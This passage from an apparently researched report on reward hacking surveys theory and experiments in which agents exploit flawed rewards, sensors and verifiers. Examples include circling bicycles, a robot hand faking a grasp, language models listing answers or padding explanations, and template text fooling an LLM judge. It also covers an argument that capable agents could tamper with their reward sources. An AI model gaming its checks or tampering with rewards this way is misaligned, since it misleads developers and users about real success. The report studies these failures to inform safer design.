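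The strength of the bias towards the distal model also depends on the agent's setting. A chess program has no reason to take seriously the idea that its reward comes from a computer on Earth that simulates chess, because "I am rewarded for winning" is so much simpler. But an agent that already has to understand cameras, phones and people can represent the log model with little added complexity. Agents with grounded rewards will often be like this, so the simplicity that favours the distal model in chess gives them little protection.

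Developers might be able to create the bias deliberately through training. The podcast's hosts suggest covering the camera a few times and telling the agent that the resulting rewards were false. Cohen replies that the agent could still fit this data with a slightly longer proximal model, in which reward is the number the camera sees unless someone has pressed the "false reward" button. He leaves open whether enough such examples could make the proximal model so complicated that the agent ignores it, and would like researchers to find out.

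Developers could also build agents that violate the planning assumptions. Cohen says he has designed one that does not explore in the usual rational way, although he doubts anyone would arrive at such a design without trying. He also agrees that an agent that optimizes only for its next few rewards should not behave as the argument predicts. Silver and Sutton's agents would lack this protection because they would pursue goals over months or years.

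Another objection is that reward shapes an agent, but the agent need not try to get it. Cohen replies that an agent that works out new goals as it goes must treat some observation as evidence of what its goal is, and can then interfere with that observation. This reply is persuasive for agents that receive such evidence while they act, but weaker for a model whose reward is computed after the task and used only to update its weights, because that model may never observe a reward.

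Cohen himself doubts that the argument applies to agents of middling ability, which is perhaps its most important limit. People would switch off an agent that visibly tampered with its reward, so the agent would lose more than it gained. This assumes that the agent foresees the shutdown and that people notice the tampering. They might miss a step count that is 10 percent too high, though they would notice a seized power station.

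### How frequent feedback can add openings

More feedback can also mean more frequent feedback. An agent that receives one reward after a six-month task has little evidence about which of its thousands of actions helped. Developers therefore often provide dense feedback, with extra rewards for signs of progress. Each sign of progress is another measure, and each can give the agent a different way to earn rewards without achieving the intended outcome.

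In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (1998), Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a distant goal. The agent would rarely have reached the goal by chance, so they also rewarded it for riding towards the goal. In their first experiments, they did not penalise it for riding away, and the agent learned to ride in circles near the starting point. It collected reward on the half of each circle that led towards the goal and lost nothing on the other half. The agent could exploit the intermediate reward in this way even though the reward for reaching the goal was sound.

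Ng, Harada and Russell, in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (1999), worked out how to add intermediate rewards, a practice known as shaping, without changing which policies are best. The designers choose a potential Φ, a number for each state that expresses how promising it is. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives the bonus

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor. For the bicycle, Φ could be minus the distance to the goal. If γ is close to 1, riding 20 metres closer earns about 20 points and riding back costs about 20, so a circle earns practically nothing. Over a whole run, the potential of each intermediate state appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and these terms cancel:

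F₁ + γF₂ + γ²F₃ + … = −Φ(s₀)

The total depends only on the starting state s₀, which the agent does not choose, so every policy receives the same total bonus. The best policy without the bonus therefore remains the best with it. Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that if a bonus does not have this form, it changes the best policy in some environment with some task reward.

The theorem does not cover errors in the task reward. If the fitness agent earns most under Plan B, Plan B will still earn the most after a potential-based bonus is added, and the bonus may help the agent find it sooner. Unless the designers set the potential to zero at the end of a task, the agent also keeps a bonus that depends on the last state. A fitness agent on a twelve-week programme could then gain reward by inflating the reading on the final day. The theorem is also about the best policies, so it does not guarantee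 that a learner with limited time will find one.

Many dense signals do not have the required form. The fitness agent's reward formula adds an amount for every step and every hour of sleep, and nothing subtracts these amounts later. They therefore become part of the goal, whatever the designers intended.

### Outcomes that arrive too late

Sometimes developers must reward an early sign of an outcome because the outcome itself comes too late to train on. Suppose a user wants to avoid heart disease ten years from now. With a discount factor of 0.99 per day, a reward a year away counts for less than 3 percent of its value, and one ten years away counts for practically nothing. Raising the factor to 0.9998 would give the distant reward about half its value, but developers would still have to wait ten years for a single result per user, and they would have replaced the agent long before then.

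So they would reward something that changes sooner, such as resting heart rate, because they expect it to predict the disease. The reward is still grounded, but it relies on a forecast of how the measurement relates to the outcome, made before anyone knows the result. Silver and Sutton object to human ratings because those are also made before the result is known. The agent can learn more about heart rate from daily measurements, but it cannot use them to test the forecast until the users' health outcomes are known.

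### Signals that the agent cannot influence

These limits all apply to more feedback of the same kind. The best defense of grounded rewards is that feedback of a different kind can help, and the world provides many signals besides the one an agent has learned to exploit.

Suppose the user also has a shoe sensor that neither the agent nor the machine can affect. Its readings are noisy, with a standard deviation of 3,000 steps a day, but they have no systematic error. On average, they show Plan A ahead by 6,000 steps. After one day of each plan, the standard error of the difference is about 4,243 steps, so the lead could easily be due to chance. After 100 days of each plan, the standard error is about 424 steps, and the lead is about 14 standard errors. The additional days made the tracker more misleading but the shoe sensor reliable, so for this purpose a rough sensor that the agent can't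 influence is more useful than a precise one that it can.

The designers still have to combine the two signals sensibly. If they average them, Plan A scores 8,000 and Plan B scores 7,000, so Plan A wins. But if a faster machine pushed the tracker to 20,000, Plan B would average 11,000 and win again. Rewarding the lower of the two readings would avoid this, but it would also punish the agent whenever the shoe sensor failed to record a real walk.

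In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent learns the reward of a state only by being in that state, so it gets no evidence that a high reward observed in a corrupt state is wrong. Everitt and colleagues give a general condition for success, which requires that the agent can also learn about a state from elsewhere. For example, a robot whose reward sensor short-circuits in the shower could go to the kitchen and ask someone whether it should stand in the shower.

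Suppose at most q states are corrupt. The agent can learn the true reward of every state if it can get information about each one from a state known to be safe, or from more than 2q different states. With more than 2q reports, at most q are wrong, so the correct reports all agree and form a majority. For example, three reports are enough if one state may be corrupt. The agent must also be able to travel between the states to collect the reports. Everitt and colleagues prove that the careful agent's average regret then falls to zero in the long run. Ordinary reinforcement learning meets the condition only if every state is known to be safe or no state is corrupt, because the only report about each state comes from that state itself. Decoupled approval, a training method in which people judge an action other than the one the agent takes, builds on the same idea.

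The condition holds only if the errors are tied to the place where the agent receives the report. That is plausible for a short-circuited sensor but less so for a person whom the agent has misled, because she still holds the false belief when she moves from the shower to the kitchen. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that mistaken human judgements probably need different assumptions. Sources can also fail together, so three trackers on the same shaking machine provide no more information than one.

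Moya and colleagues tested the value of outside information by training a small language model, Qwen2-0.5B, to replace the digits in a sequence according to given rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits. Each prompt contained a hint that was wrong except for those two digits, so the model could pass by copying it. After ordinary training, the verifier accepted 99.4 percent of the responses to test prompts, but only 2.2 percent were correct. The researchers then used audits, which reveal whether an accepted response is correct, to steer training away from hacks. When they audited every accepted response, 97.2 percent of the test responses were correct, and when they audited only a quarter of them, 95.2 percent were.

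The experiment's setup favoured both the hacking and the audits meant to correct it. The researchers planted the hint and trained the model on examples of hacks beforehand, so the collapse to 2.2 percent does not show how often such failures arise by themselves. The audits always gave the right answer, which is easy to arrange for digit sequences. The accompanying theorem assumes that the audits cover every hack the model produces and that the correction is strong enough to outweigh the verifier's reward.

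For grounded rewards, the source of the signals therefore matters more than their number. If all of the fitness agent's readings come from one tracker, a single fault or trick could distort them all. A language tutor's reward is harder to distort if an outside examiner, whom the tutor cannot contact, sets and marks the exam.

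## What happens when an imperfect measure is optimised hard?

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy, observed that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it to control something. The version now known as Goodhart's law is "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) illustrates it with exams. Exam results normally reflect what a student knows, but a strong enough incentive to do well can lead to cheating, which raises the results without adding knowledge. Similarly, people who walk more may be fitter on average, but this may not hold for people whom an agent has pushed to log more steps.

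Goodhart's law does not quantify how badly a measure misleads. That depends on the measure's errors and on how hard the agent optimises it, for example by comparing more options or training for longer.

### Choosing the highest score

Suppose the fitness agent compares many exercise plans. Each plan has a true value V, which is how much fitter it would make the user, and a measured score

M = V + E

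where E is the plan's systematic error. Let V follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and let E follow an independent normal distribution with mean 0 and variance s². The expected true value of a plan that scores m is then

m / (1 + s²)

because the scores have a variance of 1 + s², and only 1 of that comes from V. If s is 1, half of any high score is error on average. The agent picks the plan with the highest score:

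| Plans compared | Score of the chosen plan | Its true value | Shortfall | Value of the truly best plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.09 | 1.54 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 2.29 | 3.24 |

The errors average zero across all plans but are positive on average among the winners, because a plan with a large positive error is more likely to win. When the agent compares a hundred times as many plans, the shortfall and the true value both roughly double, so the user still benefits from the longer search. With a much worse measure, where s is 3, the top-scoring plan of 1,000 scores about 10.25 and is worth only about 1.03, which is still better than a plan chosen at random.

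In this example, Goodhart's law is mild. The measure exaggerates how good the chosen plan is, but more optimisation never makes the user worse off. That depends on very large errors being extremely rare and on errors being unrelated to the true values.

### Errors with heavy tails

A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of very large values falls more slowly than any exponential function. A step tracker's errors might be heavy-tailed if it is usually wrong by a few hundred steps but a software fault occasionally adds a million.

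A plan that scores 10 might have a true value of 5 and an error of 5, or a true value of 0 and an error of 10. If true values and errors are independent and normal with variance 1, the even split is about 72 billion times as likely. If the density of large errors instead falls only as 1/x⁴, the plan that is all error is about 17,000 times as likely. The expected true value is then about 0.4 for a score of 10, compared with 5 in the normal case, and about 0.04 for a score of 100, so the higher score predicts a lower true value.

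In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) consider an agent that accepts only options scoring above a threshold. They assume that the measure's error is independent of the true value and has a sufficiently heavier tail. They prove that as the threshold rises, the expected true value of the accepted options approaches the average of all options, which is what the agent would get by choosing at random.

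Chatbot developers often try to limit such problems by penalising the model for drifting away from its starting policy. They usually measure the drift by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

D = Σ P(x) log(P(x) / Q(x))

where Q(x) is the probability of response x under the starting policy and P(x) is its probability under the new one. Training then maximises the expected reward minus β × D, where β sets the strength of the penalty. The developers hope that the reward is accurate for behaviour close to what the model did at the start.

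Kwa and colleagues show that if rewards are heavy-tailed, a policy can earn an enormous reward while staying very close to the starting policy. Suppose the starting policy earns a reward above t with probability 1/t³, for large t. A new policy behaves in the same way except that it earns such a reward with probability 10/t, which adds at least about 10 to the average. The KL divergence between the two policies is about 0.15 if t is 1,000 and about 0.0003 if t is a million. With normally distributed rewards of variance 1, an average gain of 10 would require a divergence of at least 50. Since the new policy almost always behaves like the old one when t is large, its true value hardly changes, provided that true values are not also heavy-tailed.

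Training need not find such a policy, because other policies also score highly. Kwa and colleagues also tested two open reward models, networks that predict human ratings of text, and found their scores mostly consistent with light tails. That is reassuring for those models, but it is little evidence about step counters or sales records. Developers can also cap the reward, so that a million fake steps earn no more than a long walk. Capping works less well when the true values are heavy-tailed too. For example, a trading agent with capped rewards has no reason to avoid a ruinous loss more than a large one.

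Optimising a measure hard can fail even when its errors have light tails, if the errors depend on the true values. In another example from Kwa and colleagues, the measure is exact for very good and very bad options but noisy for those near the average. Almost every extremely high score then belongs to a mediocre option, so the value of the top scorers stops improving. Kwa and colleagues suspect that this kind of dependence explains why language models in earlier experiments got worse when developers optimised them too hard against a learned reward.

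### When a measure can reverse a comparison

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, ask whether a measure could ever prefer the worse of two policies. Let J₁(π) be the true reward that policy π can expect over time, and J₂(π) the measured reward. The two reward functions are hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ such that

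J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

A proxy reward and a true reward are a hackable pair if the proxy scores one policy above another while the true reward scores it below. Otherwise they are unhackable. Two policies are enough to make a pair hackable. For example, if a step tracker is used to reward walking, attaching it to a shaking machine can score higher than going for a walk, even though it involves fewer real steps.

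Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth one point to the owner. If the measure counts only the attic, cleaning the attic scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, although it is worth less to the owner. If the measure counts the attic and the bedroom, no set of rooms scores higher than another set that is worth more to the owner, so the measure is unhackable with respect to the owner's values.

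This changes if the robot can act with intermediate probabilities. A policy that always cleans just the kitchen has a true reward of 1 and a measured reward of 0. A policy that cleans just the attic, with 90 percent probability, has a true reward and a measured reward of 0.9. The second policy now scores higher on the measure, although its true reward is lower.

Skalse and colleagues prove that two different reward functions are normally hackable. Suppose a set of policies includes some policy and every small adjustment to its action probabilities. Two reward functions can then be unhackable only if they rank all the policies in the set identically, or if one of them gives every policy the same value. This is because expected reward is a weighted sum of how often a policy takes each action in each state. If the weights in two such sums differ by more than scale, some small change in behaviour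 will raise one sum and lower the other. The result also holds for sets of nearly optimal policies, because the same small adjustments are still available.

The result is different for a finite set of policies, such as twelve fixed coaching plans. Skalse and colleagues prove that every true reward then has an unhackable measure that is neither equivalent to it nor constant. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds the missing condition that the policies' action frequencies must not all lie on one line. With only two policies they always do, so a measure that distinguishes the two either ranks them the same way as the true reward or is hackable.

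This guarantees that a suitable measure exists, but not that the designers have chosen it. To check their measure, they would need to know how the true reward ranks the plans. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) applies the definition to only two policies, a trained one and a reference. Passing that test means the trained policy does not combine higher measured reward with lower true reward than the reference, but the test does not cover policies that further training might produce.

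Even if a pair is hackable, an agent may not hack its reward. The definition counts every reversal, however small, including those that involve policies the agent would never learn. Skalse and colleagues point out that an agent learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change along the way. A policy that did so while leaving the dishes dirty would still make the pair hackable. The theorem also assumes that action probabilities can vary separately in each state, which may not be true of a neural network with shared weights. It rules out a general guarantee, but designers can't use it to work out how likely or how harmful reward hacking will be.

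Simulators can cause similar reversals even when the reward function is correct. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* calls a simulator exploitable if it ranks two policies in the opposite order from their real-world ranking. The conditions that guarantee an unhackable measure for a finite set of policies do not guarantee an unexploitable simulator. An agent trained in a simulator because real outcomes take years can therefore exploit errors in the simulator as well as errors in the reward measure.

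### Why true reward can rise and then fall

Karwowski and colleagues tested how often optimising an imperfect measure helps at first and then does harm. They used small simulated environments, including grids, trees and randomly generated worlds, and made imperfect measures by mixing a true reward function with a second, randomly drawn one. They then optimised these measures increasingly hard. The true reward rose and later fell in 19.3 percent of the experiments.

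Their geometric explanation represents each policy as a point whose coordinates give how often the policy takes each action in each state. The possible points form a region with flat boundaries, because these frequencies cannot be negative and must be consistent with how the environment works. Each reward function increases fastest in one fixed direction. An optimiser moves in that direction for the imperfect measure until it reaches a boundary, then moves along the boundary towards higher scores.

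A simplified example shows how the slide can do harm. A user has nine free hours a week for walking and strength training. Suppose her true reward is the hours of walking plus twice the hours of strength training, but the measure doubles the walking instead. Starting from no exercise, the agent raises the measure fastest by adding two hours of walking for each hour of strength training:

| Stage | Walking | Strength training | Measured reward | True reward |
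|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 h | 0 h | 0 | 0 |
| All nine hours in use | 6 h | 3 h | 15 | 12 |
| Measure at its maximum | 9 h | 0 h | 18 | 9 |

Until the agent has used all the available hours, raising the measure also raises the true reward. After that, it can raise the measure only by replacing strength training with walking. Each hour it swaps adds one point to the measure and takes one from the true reward. A developer who checked the measure early in training would have seen the two rise together and concluded that the measure worked.

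The directions of the true reward and the measure are 37 degrees apart in this example. At a wall, the true reward can start to fall only if this angle is larger than the angle between the measure's direction and a line perpendicular to the wall, which is 18 degrees here. The second angle shrinks as the optimiser reaches more walls, so a fall becomes more likely with more optimisation. A fall is less likely when the measure's direction is close to the true reward's.

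Karwowski and colleagues turn this into a rule for when to stop. The designers estimate the largest angle θ by which the measure might differ from the true reward. They stop before the first step for which

gain in measured reward / change in behaviour < sin θ × the fastest possible rate of gain

In the example, once the nine hours are in use, the rate of gain drops to 32 percent of the fastest possible rate. If the designers set θ at 37 degrees, the threshold is 60 percent, so they stop with a true reward of 12. If they wrongly believe the angle is at most 10 degrees, the threshold is 17 percent, so they continue until the true reward has fallen to 9.

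The rule prevented the fall in every experiment when it was given a correct bound on the angle. It also gave up between 10 and 44 percent of the true reward on average, depending on the environment, because it stops as soon as any possible true reward within the angle could fall. It therefore suits tasks where avoiding harm matters more than getting the best result. Designers of grounded rewards may struggle to estimate the angle, though Karwowski and colleagues suggest using expensive checks such as expert judgement. They also found that the falls were less severe for agents that gave little weight to later rewards.

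Language models can follow a similar curve. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues trained a model to answer medical questions, using another language model, the verifier, to check each answer against a list of criteria. With a weak verifier, the training reward kept rising, but the model's score on HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. With a stronger verifier, the HealthBench score was still improving when training ended. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), a study of models trained with a reward they could cheat, true reward levelled off in two models when cheating began and fell in two others.

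Moya and colleagues give an exact condition for such a fall in their model of training with a verifier. With p again as the share of responses accepted and q as the share of those that are hacks, correctness falls while

p × (growth of q) > (1 − q) × (growth of p)

Suppose p is 80 percent and q is 30 percent. If acceptance rises by one percentage point and the share of hacks rises by more than about 0.9 points, correctness falls.

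### Do more capable agents exploit more?

A more capable agent can search more options and carry out more complicated plans, so it might find errors in a measure that a weaker agent would miss. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) tested this in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, using nine flawed rewards in four simulated environments: road traffic, Covid policy, blood glucose control and the Atari game Riverraid. They made the agents more capable, mainly by enlarging their neural networks. True reward fell for five of the nine, and in four of those cases the agents' behaviour also changed abruptly.

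In one traffic simulation, the agent controlled a car joining a highway. The designers wanted short journeys but rewarded high average speed. Small networks learned to merge, but larger ones stopped the car on the ramp so that the more numerous cars on the highway never had to slow down. This kept the average speed high, but the stopped car never finished its journey. Tests on the small networks would not have shown that larger ones would do this.

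Greater capability sometimes helped. In one version of Riverraid, the agent was rewarded for surviving while shooting as little as possible, but the true reward was the game's score. Larger networks flew better, survived longer and scored more points. Pan and colleagues show that greater capability can make a flawed reward more dangerous, but whether it does depends on the flaw.

However, when Mahmoud and colleagues more recently repeated their medical training with the weak verifier on models of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, the larger models did not exploit the verifier noticeably more, at least within this range. To measure exploitation, they counted how often three stronger models all disagreed when the verifier newly accepted a criterion as met. This happened in about 39 percent of cases at the start and rose by about 25 percentage points for all three sizes.

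Several benchmarks compare finished models from different developers. *SpecBench* (2026) measures the gap between coding agents' scores on visible tests and on hidden ones. Stronger models had smaller gaps, but even the strongest had one. *EvilGenie* (2025) found that reward hacking declined with capability among Anthropic's reasoning models. However, OpenAI's o4-mini and GPT-5 hacked more often than the other models on ambiguous programming problems. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), which plants loopholes in 21 text games, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 rarely hacked and won often without hacking. A model's behaviour with one kind of loophole did not predict its behaviour with another.

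Different tests can give opposite impressions of the same model. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) concludes that recent Claude models no longer show the reward hacking that users reported in earlier ones. But in *BAITBENCH* (2026), which offers agents optional shortcuts in machine learning tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest hacking rate of seven models, at 76.1 percent, and Kimi K2.5 had the lowest, at 20.8 percent.

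These comparisons cannot isolate the effect of capability, because the models also differ in their training, including any training against cheating. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, does not infer a general effect of scale from them. It also reports a more controlled comparison of two related models, in which DeepSeek-V3 exploited flaws in 0.6 percent of cases on one benchmark and R1-Zero, a version trained further with reinforcement learning, did so in 13.9 percent. The survey treats this as suggestive evidence about training, from a single family of models.

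The benchmarks test finished models on tasks with loopholes, whereas Pan and colleagues trained agents on the flawed rewards themselves. An agent that keeps learning from a grounded reward is more like the agents they trained, so a low hacking rate on a benchmark may not last.

Task difficulty may matter as well as capability. *Coding or Cheating?* found that more of the models tended to attempt hacks when a task was at the edge of what they could solve. A more capable agent can do more tasks honestly, but developers may then give it harder ones.

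## Have agents exploited sensors and verifiers in experiments?

Researchers have recorded many cases of agents exploiting verifiers, but few of agents exploiting physical sensors. Most training happens in simulators or in text, where trials are inexpensive and safe, so agents have had few chances to find faults in real hardware. One of the clearest physical cases comes from electronics and involves no AI agent in the modern sense.

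### A circuit that became a radio

*The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) describes an attempt to have a computer design an oscillator, a circuit whose output rises and falls at a steady rate, here 25,000 times a second. Engineers usually set the rate with a capacitor, but Layzell wanted an oscillator that worked without one. An evolutionary algorithm generated candidate designs, gave each a fitness score, and bred new candidates from the best. Fitness played the role that reward plays in reinforcement learning. The computer tested each candidate on physical hardware instead of in simulation. It set switches on a board that connected ten transistors, waited 5 milliseconds, and measured the output.

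Ten transistors almost never start to oscillate by chance, so a score for oscillation alone gave the search nothing to build on. Layzell therefore also rewarded a strong output signal, even if it was only noise:

fitness = a + k × (lowest f ÷ highest f) × (target − |target − f|)

Here a is the strength of the output, f is its average frequency over 20 readings, and k is a constant. The middle term rewards a steady frequency and the last term rewards one close to the target. Layzell gave circuits only a for outputs below 60 hertz, so that stray 50-hertz hum from the mains supply would earn no bonus.

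Ten of the 20 runs produced a working oscillator within 1 percent of the target frequency. Some other circuits also scored highly, but an oscilloscope showed that they produced only a weak signal with an unstable frequency. They were amplifying radio waves from PCs in the laboratory, using metal tracks on the circuit board as an aerial and an open switch to provide the very high input resistance that such a receiver needs. The signal had to hold steady for only the 2 milliseconds the computer took to measure it. A signal that wandered between 24 and 26 kilohertz, averaging 25, would have kept about 92 percent of the frequency bonus.

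In this report's terms, the circuits gamed their measure, because the frequency meter worked correctly but the formula did not account for where the signal came from. Layzell had added a reward for noise to get the search started, and it also favoured amplifiers, much as the bonus for riding towards the goal favoured circling in the bicycle experiment.

In Layzell's earlier experiments, some circuits used the oscilloscope that measured them as a path to ground, and they stopped working when he unplugged it. Another group of oscillators ran until somebody disconnected a soldering iron on a nearby workbench. These circuits did what Layzell wanted only under the conditions in which the algorithm had scored them.

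An evolutionary algorithm does not model the laboratory or plan ahead. Selecting circuits by a measured score was enough to produce the radio, so an agent would not need to understand its sensors to exploit them. The algorithm did, however, get feedback faster than most real-world agents would. The computer could try a new circuit within milliseconds, while a fitness agent might wait a day for each reading.

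A better-known example involves a simulated robot hand. In 2017 OpenAI described a system that learned from people who compared short clips of its behaviour. It was supposed to grasp a ball, but it learned to place its hand between the ball and the camera so that it appeared to be holding the ball. It misled real people, who saw the scene from only one viewpoint. There are too few physical cases to say how often a learning agent would exploit a real sensor.

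### Answers that list instead of explain

Verifiers are easier to study than sensors because researchers can often check the answers independently. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) gave language models logic puzzles about trains. Each puzzle describes several trains and their cars, and labels every train as eastbound or westbound. The model has to find a short rule that explains the labels, such as "a train is eastbound if it carries a red car". The verifier applies the model's answer to those trains and accepts it if it gives every train the correct label.

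A model can pass this check without finding a rule by listing the answers, such as "train 0 is eastbound, train 1 is eastbound." To catch such lists, Helff and colleagues renamed all the trains and cars and checked the same answer again. A rule about red cars still works after the renaming, but a list fails because it uses the old names. They counted an answer as a shortcut if it passed the original check but failed the second.

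Models from the GPT-5 family and Olmo 3, which were trained by reinforcement learning with automatic verifiers, took shortcuts. GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and Ministral, which Helff and colleagues classify as models without such training, took none. In total, the models took 40 shortcuts on the ten easier levels and 458 on the ten harder ones. GPT-5-mini took more shortcuts at higher reasoning settings, with none at low, 32 at medium and 84 at high.

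These model families differ in much more than their verifiers, so Helff and colleagues also trained two copies of one base model, one with the original verifier and one with the renaming check. A gap between the two scores opened midway through training with the original verifier and kept growing, but it stayed near zero with the renaming check. This is good evidence that the verifier caused the shortcuts, at least for puzzles of this kind.

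It is harder to know why finished models take shortcuts. The shortcuts are concentrated in the hardest puzzles, where a model may have failed to find the rule and submitted a list as a last resort. GPT-5 sometimes wrote the list as a rule that a train is eastbound if it has one of several named cars. Helff and colleagues suggest that training may have encouraged models to conceal their shortcuts. But the models are told to give a rule, so one that has only a list might write it this way just to match the requested format.

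### Text that overwhelmed a judge

A verifier that is itself a language model can fail in stranger ways. *GAIA2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark from Meta in which an agent operates a simulated phone with apps such as email, a calendar and shopping. The verifier checks every action that changes something on the phone against a reference solution. It requires an exact match for items such as email identifiers, and it uses Llama 3.3 70B, a language model, to judge whether free text means the same as the reference.

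Froger and colleagues then used this verifier as the reward for training. Their agent found a weakness in search tasks, where the verifier checks only one action, the final message to the user. In one task, the user wanted to know which contact shared the most calendar events with her. The agent's message promised the answer but then gave long template code, full of conditions and counters, and never named anyone. The judge accepted it. As training went on, the agent produced increasingly complex code of this type. Adding a check on the message's style stopped the exploit in later experiments. Froger and colleagues do not give a success rate, so their report shows that the exploit is possible but not how common it was.

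On 450 hand-labelled runs, the verifier agreed with the label 98 percent of the time, and 99 percent of the runs it accepted were real successes. A simpler verifier, which left every decision to the language model, agreed 72 percent of the time, and 53 percent of the runs it accepted were successes. But these runs came from agents using various models to work on the benchmark, and such agents are unlikely to send users a page of template code. An agent in training may send one by chance, receive a reward, and send more. Developers who want to know whether a verifier is safe to train against therefore need to test it on outputs from training, which do not exist until training begins.

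### A weak and a strong verifier

Mahmoud and colleagues trained models on science questions as well as on the medical task in which a model's HealthBench score rose and then fell. Their weak verifier, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with the majority of a panel of three stronger models on 76 to 82 percent of the criteria. Their strong verifier, GPT-OSS-120B, agreed on 92 percent. The weak verifier wrongly accepted about 10 percent of the medical criteria and 20 percent of the science criteria, and the strong one wrongly accepted about 5 percent of each.

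Those figures describe answers from before training. During training, the whole panel rejected the following shares of the criteria that each verifier newly accepted:

| Training run | Early in training | Late in training |
|---|---|---|
| Medical, weak verifier | 39% | 65% |
| Science, weak verifier | 63% | 75% |
| Medical, strong verifier | 15–21% throughout | no upward trend |
| Science, strong verifier | 19–28% throughout | no upward trend |

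A verifier that wrongly accepts one medical criterion in ten can be wrong about most of the progress it rewards, because it rewards progress when it newly credits the model with meeting a criterion. These new credits include every case in which the model has just found wording that the verifier is too lenient about, and leave out the many easy criteria that everybody agreed on from the start.

Mahmoud and colleagues classified 53,447 cases in which a verifier wrongly gave credit. In 36 percent of them, the verifier accepted an answer that met only part of a criterion, for example by giving a drug's dose but omitting a required warning. In about 35 percent, it credited something that the answer only implied or left unsupported, and in the remaining 29 percent it accepted a related but different claim. The weak verifier made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the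 proportions of the three types were nearly the same for both and hardly changed during training.

The panel can also make mistakes. Its members match human graders about as well as human graders match one another, and a mistake that all three share would not show up in the counts. Mahmoud and colleagues also found a problem that stricter checking could not have fixed. After training with the strong verifier, judge models that used the list of criteria preferred the trained model, while judge models without the list preferred the original model. The trained model's answers improved mainly in completeness, and became less factually correct, relevant and concise.

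### Generous and harsh mistakes

A verifier can give too much credit or too little. Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, compared these errors in a setting where they could calculate the true score exactly. A computer security policy allows or blocks an action based on ten features, such as the tool in use, the user's role and the destination of the data. The model has to name the features that caused the decision. There are only 124,416 possible combinations of feature values, so a program can check them all to work out which features matter in each case.

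The true score combines two things, how many of the features that the model names are relevant, and how fully these features account for the decision. Before reinforcement learning, the model scored 0.731 on policies it had not seen. Arunkumar and colleagues then trained copies of it for 150 steps with different verifiers. Where they ran a verifier twice, both results appear here:

| Verifier used in training | Its mistake | True score afterwards |
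|---|---|---|
| Exact | None | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Sufficiency check | Ignores irrelevant features in the answer | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Recall check | Ignores irrelevant features in the answer | 0.692 |
| Outcome check | Looks only at "allow" or "block" | 0.714 |
| 5% noise | Misreads one feature in 20 | 0.821 |
| 15% noise | Misreads about one feature in seven | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Outdated policy | Lacks one of the policy's rules | 0.875, 0.840 |
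| Language model judge | Extracts features imperfectly | 0.865 |

The sufficiency check tests whether the named features are enough to determine the decision. A model can always satisfy it by naming more features, and the trained model learned to do so. In one of the two runs, the average number of features it named rose from 5.1 to 8.6, and in one answer late in the run it named eight although only three mattered. At the end of the other run, the verifier reported a score of 0.940, which would have looked excellent to a developer who couldn't see that the true score was 0.667.

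The model trained on the sufficiency check learned the wrong thing, whereas the outcome check did harm because the model trained on it stopped learning. That model's answers all contained the right decision already, so they all earned full marks. The training method relies on differences in marks between answers to the same question, and there were none in 137 of the 150 steps.

The outdated policy was much too harsh, since it reported scores more than 0.3 below the true ones. It still did no harm, because it mostly ranked better explanations above worse ones, and the training method depends on the ranking. Arunkumar and colleagues accordingly define a verifier's selection error, s, as how often it prefers the worse of two explanations. The outcome check is no better than a coin toss, and the sufficiency check gets about one comparison in five wrong. In the original experiments, the loss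 of true score, compared with training on the exact verifier, was roughly

loss ≈ β × s × u

where u is the share of training steps from which the model could learn anything. The coefficient β was 1.81 for generous verifiers and 0.77 for harsh ones. If a verifier misranks 20 percent of pairs and half of the steps are informative, the formula gives a loss of about 0.18 if the verifier is generous and 0.08 if it is harsh. The explanation they offer is that a generous mistake rewards a bad habit that the model can then practise, while a harsh one withholds reward from good answers and wastes part of the training.

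The direction of this result is more certain than its size. When Arunkumar and colleagues repeated the experiment with other software, models and settings, the sufficiency check did harm in all ten repeats, and in seven the harm was clearly beyond chance. But the losses ranged from 0.017 to 0.096, compared with 0.218 originally, and none of the causes they tested explained the difference. Generous verifiers again did more harm per misranked pair, by a factor that could plausibly be between 1 and 10. All of the models had about 4 billion parameters or fewer, which is small by current standards, and the task always involved the same kind of explanation.

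In one repeat of the experiment, the model Phi-3.5-mini lost almost nothing when it started training with a true score of 0.672. After more preparation raised its starting score to 0.764, it lost 0.087 with the same verifier. Apparently, only the more capable version was able to learn the exploit.

Such damage can easily escape notice. Arunkumar and colleagues tested the models on real security policies from public sources. The model that had learned to pad its explanations named nearly every feature, and its answers tied for the lowest share of relevant features. It still had the highest combined score of all the models tested, because naming nearly everything happened to raise that score on these policies.

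If sensors behave like these verifiers, the kind of error matters more than the amount. An agent loses some deserved reward when a step tracker misses steps because its user is pushing a pram, but it can exploit a tracker that counts shaking as steps.

### Loopholes that researchers plant

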